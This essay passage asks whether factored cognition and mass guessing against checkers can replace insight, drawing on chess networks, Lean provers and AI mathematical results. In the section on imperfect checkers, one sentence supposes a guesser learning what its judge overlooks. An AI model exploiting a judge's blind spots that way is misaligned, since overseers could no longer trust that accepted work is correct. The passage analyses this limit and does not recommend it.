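Harth replies that there is no separate intuitive way of thinking. People call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards, however they reached it. They don't observe the computation that produces 40 from 5 × 8, but they don't call the answer intuitive because they could easily justify it by adding. On this view, nearly all the steps of any thought are hidden.

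This makes the problem for factored cognition worse. Harth uses the term "primitives", which he takes from a fellow researcher, for the computations a brain can run without conscious steps. A computer scientist has a primitive for 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while most people have to double 2 nine times. Ramanujan had one that immediately suggested solutions to a class of problems. A divided process can't take primitives apart, so it must either rely on the ones its workers already have or help them acquire new ones. People acquire them mainly through talent and long experience.

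Chunks and templates give Harth's primitives a plausible mechanism, and chess gives a rough idea of how much practice they take. Simon and Chase estimated that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours of practice, or 40,000 sessions of 15 minutes. Factored cognition could supply that many sessions, since adding one more level to Ought's example of 10,101 sessions would give more than a million. But each worker keeps at most 15 minutes of the experience, and primitives form as experience accumulates in one memory.

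Harth accepts that a tree could start with experts and that its workers would learn a little, but he thinks they could not add much to what they already knew. Ought's textbook exercises raise the same difficulty. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah says that iterated amplification would have the same limit, if the limit is real, because it starts from humans who have only ten minutes each.

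The 2¹⁰ example also suggests that someone who lacks a primitive can sometimes replace it with many smaller steps. The chess computer Deep Blue did this when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched through enormous numbers of positions, without anything like a grandmaster's understanding of them. So a problem takes more work when a primitive is missing, and whether it becomes impossible depends on how many small steps are needed to replace the primitive.

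### Patterns that leave the room

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, raised a different difficulty in a comment on another of Harth's posts. He pictures understanding as a vast number of small routines that run in parallel, each activating when it recognises something. In chess, one routine might produce the idea of protecting the queen, and another the idea of moving a pawn. Imagining the pawn move brings up a new position, which activates other routines.

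Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague proposes an idea, then says they tried it last week and explains why it failed. In factored cognition, he says, each person presents a report and leaves, so they are gone when their knowledge becomes relevant. This made him "cautiously pessimistic". Harth agreed this was a problem but thought it might be solvable.

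One solution is to consult every worker about each position. Suppose a master's 50,000 patterns were written down and a worker could compare a position with 100 of them in one 15-minute session. Then 500 workers could check any position against the whole store. This would take 125 hours of work for something a master does in seconds, but the total work would grow only in proportion to the number of positions. A store of patterns can therefore be divided for lookup, though this takes much more work, but not exponentially more.

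Chess patterns can be written down, at least for remembering positions. Gobet and Simon's program collected up to 70,000 of them from several thousand grandmaster positions. But it recorded where the pieces stood, not which move to play for each pattern. A player can also take in a chessboard at a glance, whereas each worker who returned to a half-finished proof would first have to read it, which was also a problem in Ought's relay.

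### Giving every worker the same intuition

A tree of workers that can't build a store of patterns could still use one built elsewhere. A neural network could learn the patterns in a long training run, and engineers could give every worker access to a copy. Human masters can't share their experience this way. The learning would still happen in one place, but a worker with only 15 minutes could start with the equivalent of years of practice.

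Neural networks show that this is feasible, at least in chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind network that learned to approximate Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches many moves ahead. The network chooses a move directly from the board, without explicit search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that it has 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess.

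Other networks do as well or better. BT4, from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, plays at grandmaster level using only the part of its system that proposes moves, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a related network finding the only move that saves a draw. The move sets up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. These networks may look ahead internally, so their skill may not be pure recognition, but that doesn't matter to a worker who only needs a good suggestion.

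Search still adds some playing strength. DeepMind's network did not fully match Stockfish 16, and its developers claim grandmaster strength only against human opponents. In April 2026, Stockfish and Leela were rated 3652 and 3444 with search, but these ratings come from a list for chess programs and cannot be compared with the Lichess rating.

Such a network's knowledge may be much easier to copy than to put into words. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no language model was known in April 2026 to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in language, although far smaller networks play at grandmaster level without it. The comparison is uneven, because the small networks were trained only on chess, and language models have improved since. But it suggests that workers would do better to consult the network directly than to rely on a written account of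 its reasons. They would then be acting on suggestions that no one could fully explain, which gives up part of what made factored cognition attractive for alignment.

The networks also learned from searches that already produced useful moves. DeepMind's learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and Leela's learned by playing against itself with the help of search. A network for mathematics could learn from proofs people have already written, but to go beyond them it would need a supply of new ones.

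## Can mass guessing against a cheap checker replace insight?

One way to get new proofs is to make a great many attempts and let a checker throw out the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose each independent attempt succeeds with probability p. When p is one in a million, a million attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 693,000 give an even chance. When p is small, an even chance takes about 0.693/p attempts, so an idea that is half as likely takes twice as many attempts to find.

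Each of these halvings is one bit of surprise. An idea that comes up once in 1,024 attempts has 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. Each further bit doubles the number of attempts needed. At 40 bits, an even chance of finding the idea takes about 760 billion attempts. A computer that works a thousand times faster than a mathematician can therefore make up for only about ten bits of missing insight.

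How surprising an idea is depends on who is guessing. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 80-year-old estimate of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Schneier (2026) writes in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that the disproof uses algebraic number theory, and that an expert in that field who had set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded. But such experts had no particular reason to work on the problem. The idea was very surprising to most people who did work on it, and perhaps much less so to a model that knows both geometry and algebraic number theory.

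### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, described the theoretical extreme of guessing, a method that guesses programs that might find a solution instead of guessing the solution directly. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of L bits about 2^(−L) of the total time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Whenever a program prints a candidate, a checker tests it, and the search stops at the first one that passes.

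If a program of L bits can find and check a solution in T steps, Levin's search finds one in at most about 2^L × T steps. The factor 2^L doesn't depend on the problem's size, so the search is as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor. The work also divides perfectly among many workers, because each one only has to advance one program by a few steps and pass it on. If P = NP, Levin's search already finds short proofs in polynomial time.

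The constant makes the method useless in practice. For a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, it is about 10³⁰¹. DeepMind's chess network has 270 million parameters, and even with one bit per parameter the constant would have about 81 million digits. Training finds such a network with much less computation because it can improve the parameters gradually instead of having to guess them all correctly at once.

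### What repeated sampling achieves

Sampling from a trained language model lies between blind search and insight. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On a set of real software bugs, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On school and competition mathematics, small models' coverage passed 95% after 10,000 attempts.

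Average coverage grew more slowly than the formula predicts for any one problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explained why. Each problem's failure rate falls exponentially, but p differs enormously between problems. Suppose a tenth of the problems have a p of 1/10, another tenth have 1/100, another tenth 1/1,000, and so on. Solving each additional tenth of the problems then takes roughly ten times as many attempts.

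Generating a correct attempt is useful only if something can pick it out. For mathematics problems, *Large Language Monkeys* used the benchmark's answers to identify the correct attempts. When it instead used a majority vote or another model's scores to choose an answer, accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. A majority vote misses rare correct answers, such as one that appears once in 10,000 attempts.

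A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits guessing in a different way. Suppose one attempt in a million is right, and the checker accepts one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. For every right answer that passes, about 100 wrong ones do too, so an accepted answer has about a 1% chance of being right. Making more attempts doesn't change that chance. For an accepted answer to be more likely right than wrong, the checker has to accept wrong attempts less often than the guesser produces right ones. Each extra bit of surprise halves the rate at which the guesser produces right answers, so it also halves the error rate the checker can have.

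Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this limit in programming benchmarks, where the automatic tests miss some faulty programs. They report in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that weaker models produced more faulty programs that passed the tests. No number of attempts could raise a weaker model to the accuracy that a sufficiently strong one reached in a single attempt. When a wrong answer did more harm than no answer, the best number of attempts was typically below ten.

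Mass guessing works best in mathematics because Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof. If a human judge wrongly accepts one bad argument in a hundred, mass guessing is useful only for ideas that turn up at least about once in a hundred guesses (six or seven bits of surprise), because with rarer ideas most of the accepted arguments would be bad. The limit is stricter if the guesser learns what the judge overlooks.

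### The Jacobian conjecture

A 2026 result shows how large the difference between finding and checking can be. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and uses polynomials to turn it into another list of the same length. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that if one can undo such a map near every point, then a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere. One can test whether a map can be undone near every point by calculating its Jacobian determinant, an expression built from the map's rates of change, and checking that it is a nonzero constant.

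On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. It turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check these three values with school arithmetic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the example in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

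Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a counterexample. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients. The determinant of a map of that degree can have 1,329 coefficients besides its constant term, all of which must be zero.

The counterexample has 16 terms when multiplied out, with whole-number coefficients between −12 and 12. Someone who knew this in advance, and knew that the degree was at most seven, would still have roughly 3 × 10⁴⁹ maps to try in a blind search. Relabelling the variables or flipping signs gives further solutions, but far too few to make the search feasible.

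Mathematicians later found an explanation that makes the map far less surprising. In Tao's account, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic arises in three ways. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is t − 1 times t² − 5t + 6, but t − 2 or t − 3 could also be the linear factor. Three inputs therefore give the same output, as in the counterexample. A condition that keeps the root of the linear factor different from the roots of the quadratic makes the multiplication reversible near every point.

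This map is four-dimensional, but its inputs don't form the ordinary four-dimensional space that the conjecture requires. Tao therefore restricts it to a three-dimensional slice. If slices related by symmetry count as the same, there are only three kinds, and the inputs form ordinary three-dimensional space for exactly one of them.

Someone who starts from multiplying polynomials and thinks of taking slices has three cases to try, instead of 10⁴⁹. Nearly all the insight is in choosing that starting point. But Tao worked out this explanation after the map was known, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map. Schneier's essay suggests that the model combined some learned intuition with extensive search.

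### Ten results and an unknown number of failures

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems. It said mathematicians had made no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. An internal version of its model Astra found the arguments and then formalised them in Lean. One result is the first construction of a non-sofic group, meaning a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Another shows that if every pair of people in a set is linked in one of k colours, and no three people are all linked in the same colour, the maximum size of the set grows faster than any exponential in k.

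OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) used to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, or about $200 per problem, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) read it as less than $2,000 for each. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

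Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that the team had tried other major problems and failed, and had not spent much on any of them. Without a count of these failures, the cost per success is unknown. If OpenAI had spent $200 on each of 100 problems and solved ten, each solution would have cost $2,000, including the failed attempts.

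Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within 24 hours. He thought only one of the solutions used essentially the same argument as Astra's. These five problems therefore didn't depend on a single extremely rare idea. But Alpöge started with problems that Astra had already shown a model could solve, which made success much more likely than on a typical open problem.

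In October, OpenAI published many more results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) counts 372 that solve an open problem or make substantial progress on one. The model attempted about 4,000 research problems during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If all 372 came from those attempts, the success rate was about 9%.

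A rate of one in eleven is far higher than one in a million, so blind luck can't explain these results, and the model's guesses must already have been good. But the rate is an average over problems, and p could be close to zero for most of the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI could also publish whichever solutions it found, whereas an AI system trained by iterated amplification has to answer the question it is given and can't make up for failing on one problem by solving another.

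### Gowers on pruning

A few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, Gowers asked what kind of search lies behind such successes. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), he calls the results extraordinarily impressive. But he argues that if language models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they are fast enough that they would already have produced many more.

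The most famous results at that point were nearly all examples or counterexamples. Gowers doubts that this is because models have a special talent for statements of the form "there exists". Vinogradov's theorem has this form, since it states that there exists a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes, but everyone regards it as a theorem rather than an example. People who prove theorems also search for things that might exist, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work. So he looks for the explanation in how models search.

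He notes that models clearly know a great deal of mathematics and are fast enough to make many failed attempts. He therefore expects them to do best where the right method is to try many ideas, none of them especially new, until one works. People might still do better where the solver has to study one problem in more depth. Experts' reactions give this some support. They are often amazed at first, then decide on closer inspection that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint.

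Gowers goes through eight ways of looking for an example. He thinks models should be well suited to four of them, which are trying standard examples, building an object step by step to meet a list of easy conditions, choosing one at random, and showing that almost every object works. Three others depend more on judging whether an approach is getting anywhere:

- leave the object unspecified and find out what conditions it must satisfy
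- try to prove that no such object exists and see where the proof fails
- make a guess, work out what is wrong with it, and improve it

Leaving the object unspecified is the placeholder method from Gowers's own programme, but someone still has to decide which conditions are worth pursuing.

He calls this judgement a "nose" for progress, and thinks people still have a better one. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also reported reducing his question to a narrower one, which he found encouraging at first, but not after it had happened five times without any obvious progress.

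Gowers gives two reasons why scale alone might not fix this. One is his earlier point that models learn from papers that don't show how their authors found the ideas. People don't learn much about research from other mathematicians' experience either, but they do learn by doing it themselves. The second is that a model with enough compute for a large search has less need to prune. It may be searching in a way that would be hopelessly inefficient for a person, on problems still small enough for this not to matter.

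The difference would then show up when the search tree is both deep and wide. Suppose a proof requires 30 choices in a row. A solver who makes each one correctly a tenth of the time gets the whole sequence right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A solver who is right a fifth of the time needs about a billionth as many. If nothing reveals a wrong choice before the end, a modest improvement in judgement helps more than any plausible increase in speed.

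One of OpenAI's ten results fits only part of this account. Henry Yuen, who had spent years on the problem, said that Astra's proof begins where his 2016 paper stopped and uses techniques that specialists in another field probably know. That matches Gowers's description of wide knowledge. But Yuen also wanted to know how the model had chosen its approach, and at that point in its published narration of its thinking he found a leap of intuition. The narration doesn't show whether the model recognised a good idea or came to it after many bad ones.

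Gowers suggests testing which kinds of problem weaker models can solve when they have been partly shielded from the mathematical literature. He also suggests training models with a penalty for exploring too many dead ends. He would accept a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem as a sign that models had caught up. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, without three of them lying on a line. The best upper bound had been only slightly smaller than 3ⁿ, and a short proof using an unexpected method reduced it to about 2.756ⁿ.

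He expected rapid progress and said that his post might soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August. The imbalance between examples and theorems disappeared within about three months. The results on Landau–Siegel zeros and on VP and VNP are theorems, and so is the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved it in November with 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who said that until then one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easier for it.

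It is harder to tell whether models now prune as well as people. A five-page proof that experts had missed for decades could have come from good judgement or from trying a great many short arguments. The Riemann proof is too long for anyone to have read in full. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until mathematicians understand the proof, they can't judge whether its method is as new and natural as the cap-set argument.

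### Whole attempts and divided attempts

Repeated sampling and factored cognition can both use many copies of one model, but in repeated sampling each copy makes a complete attempt. It reads the problem, chooses an approach, gives it up, tries another and writes the proof, and it can look back at its earlier work throughout. Adding copies adds attempts without dividing the thinking within each one. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. These results show that a machine can find proofs, but not that workers with 15 minutes each can do so.

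A tree of workers could also use mass guessing. It would need a way to make the guesses differ, since copies of one person given the same question may all have the same idea. A coordinator could give each copy a different theorem or example to start from.

The larger obstacle is that the checker tests only finished proofs, so it can't reject a true lemma that is no use. Suppose the right idea comes up once in a million guesses, and it takes 100 sessions of 15 minutes to find out whether a guess leads anywhere. An even chance of success then takes about 17 million hours, or nearly 9,000 working years. If the idea comes up once in a hundred guesses, it takes about 1,700 hours, which is less than the 2,500 hours in Ought's example of a two-level tree. Mass guessing can therefore replace a small amount of insight in a divided system, but it soon takes too long as the missing idea gets more surprising.

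Good subgoals greatly reduce the amount of guessing needed, as they did for the early programs, because a checker can confirm each step separately. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 99% of the time, about 1,010 short attempts are enough, whereas an attempt at the whole proof succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. Some AI systems of 2025 and 2026 search this way, splitting a theorem into lemmas and attempting each one separately.

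## Did the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 find proofs by dividing the work?

Provers that split theorems into lemmas mostly run the same loop. A language model writes a proof in ordinary prose, then turns it into a formal sketch, which states every lemma exactly but leaves the proofs blank. A program calls the model separately to fill each blank, and Lean checks the results. If some lemmas remain unproved, the model receives a list of them and revises the sketch.

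*Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover of this kind called Delta Prover. It uses Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, without extra training on Lean. It first attempts the whole theorem, reading Lean's error messages and repairing the proof until it passes or the budget runs out. It writes a sketch only if that fails.

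### Eighty-three lemmas for one olympiad problem

Problem 1 of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for every function f from the integers to the integers such that, for all a and b,

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)).

Repairing whole proofs of this problem failed after 1,024 calls. Delta Prover used a sketch to split the proof into 83 lemmas, which took about four calls each, or about 332 in total.

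The proof behind the sketch is short. Write c for f(0).

1. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = 2f(b) + c.
2. Setting b = 0 gives f(f(a)) = f(2a) + 2c. Comparing this with step 1 gives f(2a) = 2f(a) − c.
3. Setting b = 1 gives f(f(a + 1)) = f(2a) + 2f(1). Substituting the first two results gives f(a + 1) = f(a) + f(1) − c.
4. So f changes by the same amount m at every step, which means that f(a) = ma + c.
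5. Putting this into step 1 gives m² = 2m and mc = 2c. Either f is zero everywhere, or f(a) = 2a + c.

The lemmas are much smaller than these steps. One of them only restates the original equation with *a* replaced by 0. A worker given such a lemma needs to know Lean but hardly any mathematics.

The ideas in this proof are the three substitutions. One call produced them when it wrote the prose version, and another turned that version into the sketch. Both calls received the whole problem. The formal statement also included the answer, which the human contestants had to find for themselves.

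Factored cognition allows the first worker to see the whole question, so this doesn't break its rules. The problem fits on one line, and a well-trained model can plan the proof in one session. The result shows that short tasks are enough to carry out such a plan, but not what happens when the planning takes longer than a session. It also covers only one problem, which Zhou and colleagues chose because earlier provers had failed on it.

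Delta Prover's overall score is weaker evidence about whether dividing the work helped. It solved 95.9% of miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 competition-style test problems, while the same model making independent attempts solved 49.1%. Both had up to 16,384 calls per problem. But the independent attempts used neither sketches nor repair, so the gap doesn't measure what the sketches alone contributed.

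Zhou and colleagues also tested repair without sketches. With 1,024 calls per problem, the model generally did better repairing one proof repeatedly than starting many new ones. A prover therefore gains from seeing its earlier mistakes. Dividing the work can remove some of that benefit, because a new worker hasn't seen those mistakes.

### Equal budgets, with and without memory

Two MIT master's theses from May 2026 compare divided and undivided attempts with newer models. Each task is to write a program and a Lean proof that it meets a given specification. The tasks aren't research mathematics, but the proofs often need lemmas, and Lean checks them in the same way.

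In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 up to 50 calls for each of 423 tasks. A single agent that could search Lean's mathematical library and read error messages solved 95.0% of them.

In the divided version, a parent agent gave several subagents different advice about strategy. Each subagent could make up to five calls and then wrote a short report. The parent could save a partly finished proof for the next round to continue. This system solved 67.8% of the tasks. Calls by the parent and the subagents all counted towards the same limit of 50.

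The subagents inherited the parent's decisions and the current state of the proof, but not the library searches that earlier subagents had made, so they spent much of their time repeating those searches. In the first round, subagents ran about 11 searches for every proof they submitted, compared with about five for the single agent. Ought's relay players had a similar problem when they spent their ten minutes reading notes.

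Most of the divided system's successes didn't involve combining partial results either. On 52.2% of the tasks, one of the first subagents submitted a complete proof. The later rounds, where the parent could build on earlier work, added only 15.6 percentage points.

Yao then gave subagents up to ten calls and let the parent resume an earlier subagent with its full history. The success rate rose to 81.8%, and then to 88.2% when new subagents could also start from an earlier subagent's history. The second increase is better evidence that memory helped, because the first change also made sessions longer.

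The single agent kept its largest advantage on the hardest group, 62 tasks called BigNum. It solved 87.1% of them, compared with 72.6% for the best divided system, and both used about 140,000 tokens per task. After 20 calls the single agent had solved only 20 of these tasks, two fewer than the divided system. It solved another 22 in the next ten calls.

Yao suggests that the agent may have switched from its first strategy too late. If so, a fresh subagent could help by trying a different strategy earlier. The single agent still finished ahead, which Yao attributes to tasks that require long, uninterrupted work on one approach. With the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, the two systems were much closer, at 57.0% and 54.8% of all tasks.

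These experiments test the loss of memory more directly than they test splitting a proof into lemmas, since most subagents attempted a complete solution. They also favor the divided system, because even the subagents with the least history knew more about the earlier work than Ought's workers would.

### Letting each lemma have its own sketch

Yao counts two other provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Hilbert, among systems that draft a sketch and then fill it in. Hilbert does this recursively, so a lemma too hard to prove directly can get its own sketch. This is closer to HCH than a single sketch is, because separate calls can also choose the later lemmas.

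*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) presents a recursive system inspired by Hilbert. On 26 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 12 by writing a solution and repairing it up to five times. The best recursive version solved 18, but it used 3,231 model calls in total, about 20 times the 159 used by direct repair. Tan describes the system as a way to get more successes by using more computation.

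The intermediate versions show that splitting alone didn't produce the gain. A version with one level of lemmas and no strong repair loop solved seven tasks, fewer than direct repair. Adding a strong repair loop raised this to 14. Making the decomposition recursive lowered it to 11, despite using about 1,000 more calls. Later versions did better with more effective repair and checks on whether the search was making progress. With only 26 tasks, the drop of three could easily be chance, but these results don't suggest that deeper recursion helps by itself.

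The recursive system found proofs for seven of 42 harder tasks that simpler methods had failed to solve, though it again had a large budget of 7,354 model calls.

Tan's other benchmark comes from the verification of a cryptography library. Each task lists helper statements that the prover must prove before the main theorem, so people had already supplied part of the decomposition. Direct repair with access to Lean's tools solved five of 30 tasks, while the recursive system solved two. Tan found that the recursive system often spent its budget on decompositions that left nothing worth repairing.

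| Test | Undivided attempt | Divided attempt | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problem, Zhou and colleagues | Failed | Solved | 1,024 undivided, about 332 divided |
| 423 program proofs, Yao | 95.0% | 67.8%, or 88.2% with inherited history | Up to 50 per task for each |
| 26 program proofs, Tan | 12 solved | 18 solved | 159 undivided, 3,231 divided |
| 30 cryptography tasks, Tan | 5 solved | 2 solved | 2,102 undivided, at least 2,084 divided |

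The last row is only a rough comparison, because the recursive run hadn't finished when Tan recorded its calls, and some calls can cost much more than others.

The results for the olympiad problem and the program proofs don't necessarily contradict each other. Once someone has written down the three substitutions, most of the olympiad proof is routine algebra, and an error in one line doesn't affect how to prove the next. In the program proofs, a failed attempt often gives the prover information it needs later, such as which library theorem doesn't apply.

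Training makes other provers' results harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues list DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as solving 88.9% of miniF2F with 8,192 attempts per problem. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller version of that prover to call Lean and correct itself within one continuous chain of reasoning. This raised its score with 128 attempts by two percentage points, to 78.2%.

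Tan reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems, and places it among systems that improved through training in which Lean checked their proofs. These provers differ in both training and search method, so their scores don't show how much dividing the work helped.

### A million steps with a known method

The most extreme division of work in that period was on a puzzle rather than a proof. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

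Each model call produced only the next move, and this didn't require information about the other million moves. A simple rule gives the whole solution. Every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk one peg further round the circle, always in the same direction. Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. With two disks, the small one goes from A to B, the large one from A to C, and the small one from B to C.

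To prevent errors, the system sampled answers for each move until one led the others by a fixed number of votes. Suppose each answer independently has a 99.9% chance of being right. With only one answer per move, the system would get every move right about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ attempts. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of getting a given move wrong falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1%.

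This is strong evidence that dividing a long computation into very small pieces can keep it accurate. But people already knew the method and put it in the instructions. Nobody asked the workers to find the rule by looking at one position each.

In the lemma-splitting provers, the workers who fill in a sketch may have to find a proof of their lemma, which takes more than following a rule. But they usually don't choose the lemma themselves.

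### The unit distance and 3-SAT results

The content of the unit distance disproof doesn't show how many agents or contexts the work involved, or who chose the lemmas. One model that knew both geometry and algebraic number theory could have combined them during a single long attempt. A tree of workers could also have combined them, because every worker could be a copy of that model.

The origin of the 3-SAT algorithm is better documented. Anthropic says in a provenance statement that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. So no person chose the lemmas for the core algorithm, though a person presumably chose the problem.

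The statement doesn't say how many agents took part or how much of the earlier work each could see. Even a model that could read a million tokens at once couldn't have read all fourteen million (roughly ten million words) together, so the run must have involved summaries, notes or separate contexts. But one agent that summarizes its own work and continues is very different from hundreds of agents that each see one short question.

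A tree of workers could produce as much text as Claude did. Ought's example of a two-level tree has 10,101 sessions, so each worker would need to write about 1,400 tokens, or 1,000 words. But a token count doesn't show how much of the earlier text each new idea depended on, which is what matters here.

Dent reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so many AI proofs plausibly came from one long attempt. But this doesn't establish how either company's model found its 3-SAT algorithm.

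### Sixty agents on the zeta function

The clearest documented case of divided work is a smaller result that preceded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known family, lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least a certain share of these zeros do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound.

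Anthropic describes two sessions that used 31 million output tokens in total. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner asked it to try again.

This time Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

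This is a real division of research, and no person organised it. But the account is more specific about how the subagents tested ideas than about where the successful idea came from. Scientific American says the subagents vetted the approaches the coordinating Claude was pursuing. It also links this vetting to the 650 failed ideas, whereas Anthropic places those ideas in the first session and the 60 subagents in the second.

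The subagents' tasks could also be large. If 60 subagents had written all 31 million tokens, each would have averaged about 500,000. They probably wrote less, since the total includes the first session and the coordinator's work. Even a tenth of that is far more than a person could write in 15 minutes. So the run is evidence that research can be divided among capable agents with substantial projects, but it doesn't test subtasks with limited context.

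The result was also much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that none of these approaches offered a path to the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would allow exceptions, because a finite number of exceptions is 0% of infinitely many zeros.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the full hypothesis had much more human direction. In a statement Zvi quotes, Levent Alpöge says he had started to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and then guided the work to the right analogous situation. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

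Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. Part of the proof derives from a method by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a setting where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

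The number of repeats is called multiplicity. Differentiating the polynomial detects it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, so a sum up to a million would need 1,000 links. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

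In hindsight, it is easy to write a subquestion that leads to this idea, such as "What could replace multiplicity when we work with whole numbers?" A worker who knew about theta lifts might have answered it in a short session. But to write it, someone first had to know that Stepanov's method was the right model, that multiplicity was the missing part, and that the answer should fit the ideas from the toy setting. By then, Alpöge and Claude had worked together for months.

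Some of the work also passed between groups as finished results, like Hadamard's relay-results, which one worker can pass to another. Zvi notes that the timeline in Alpöge's letter begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a determinant related to Stepanov's method. It ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

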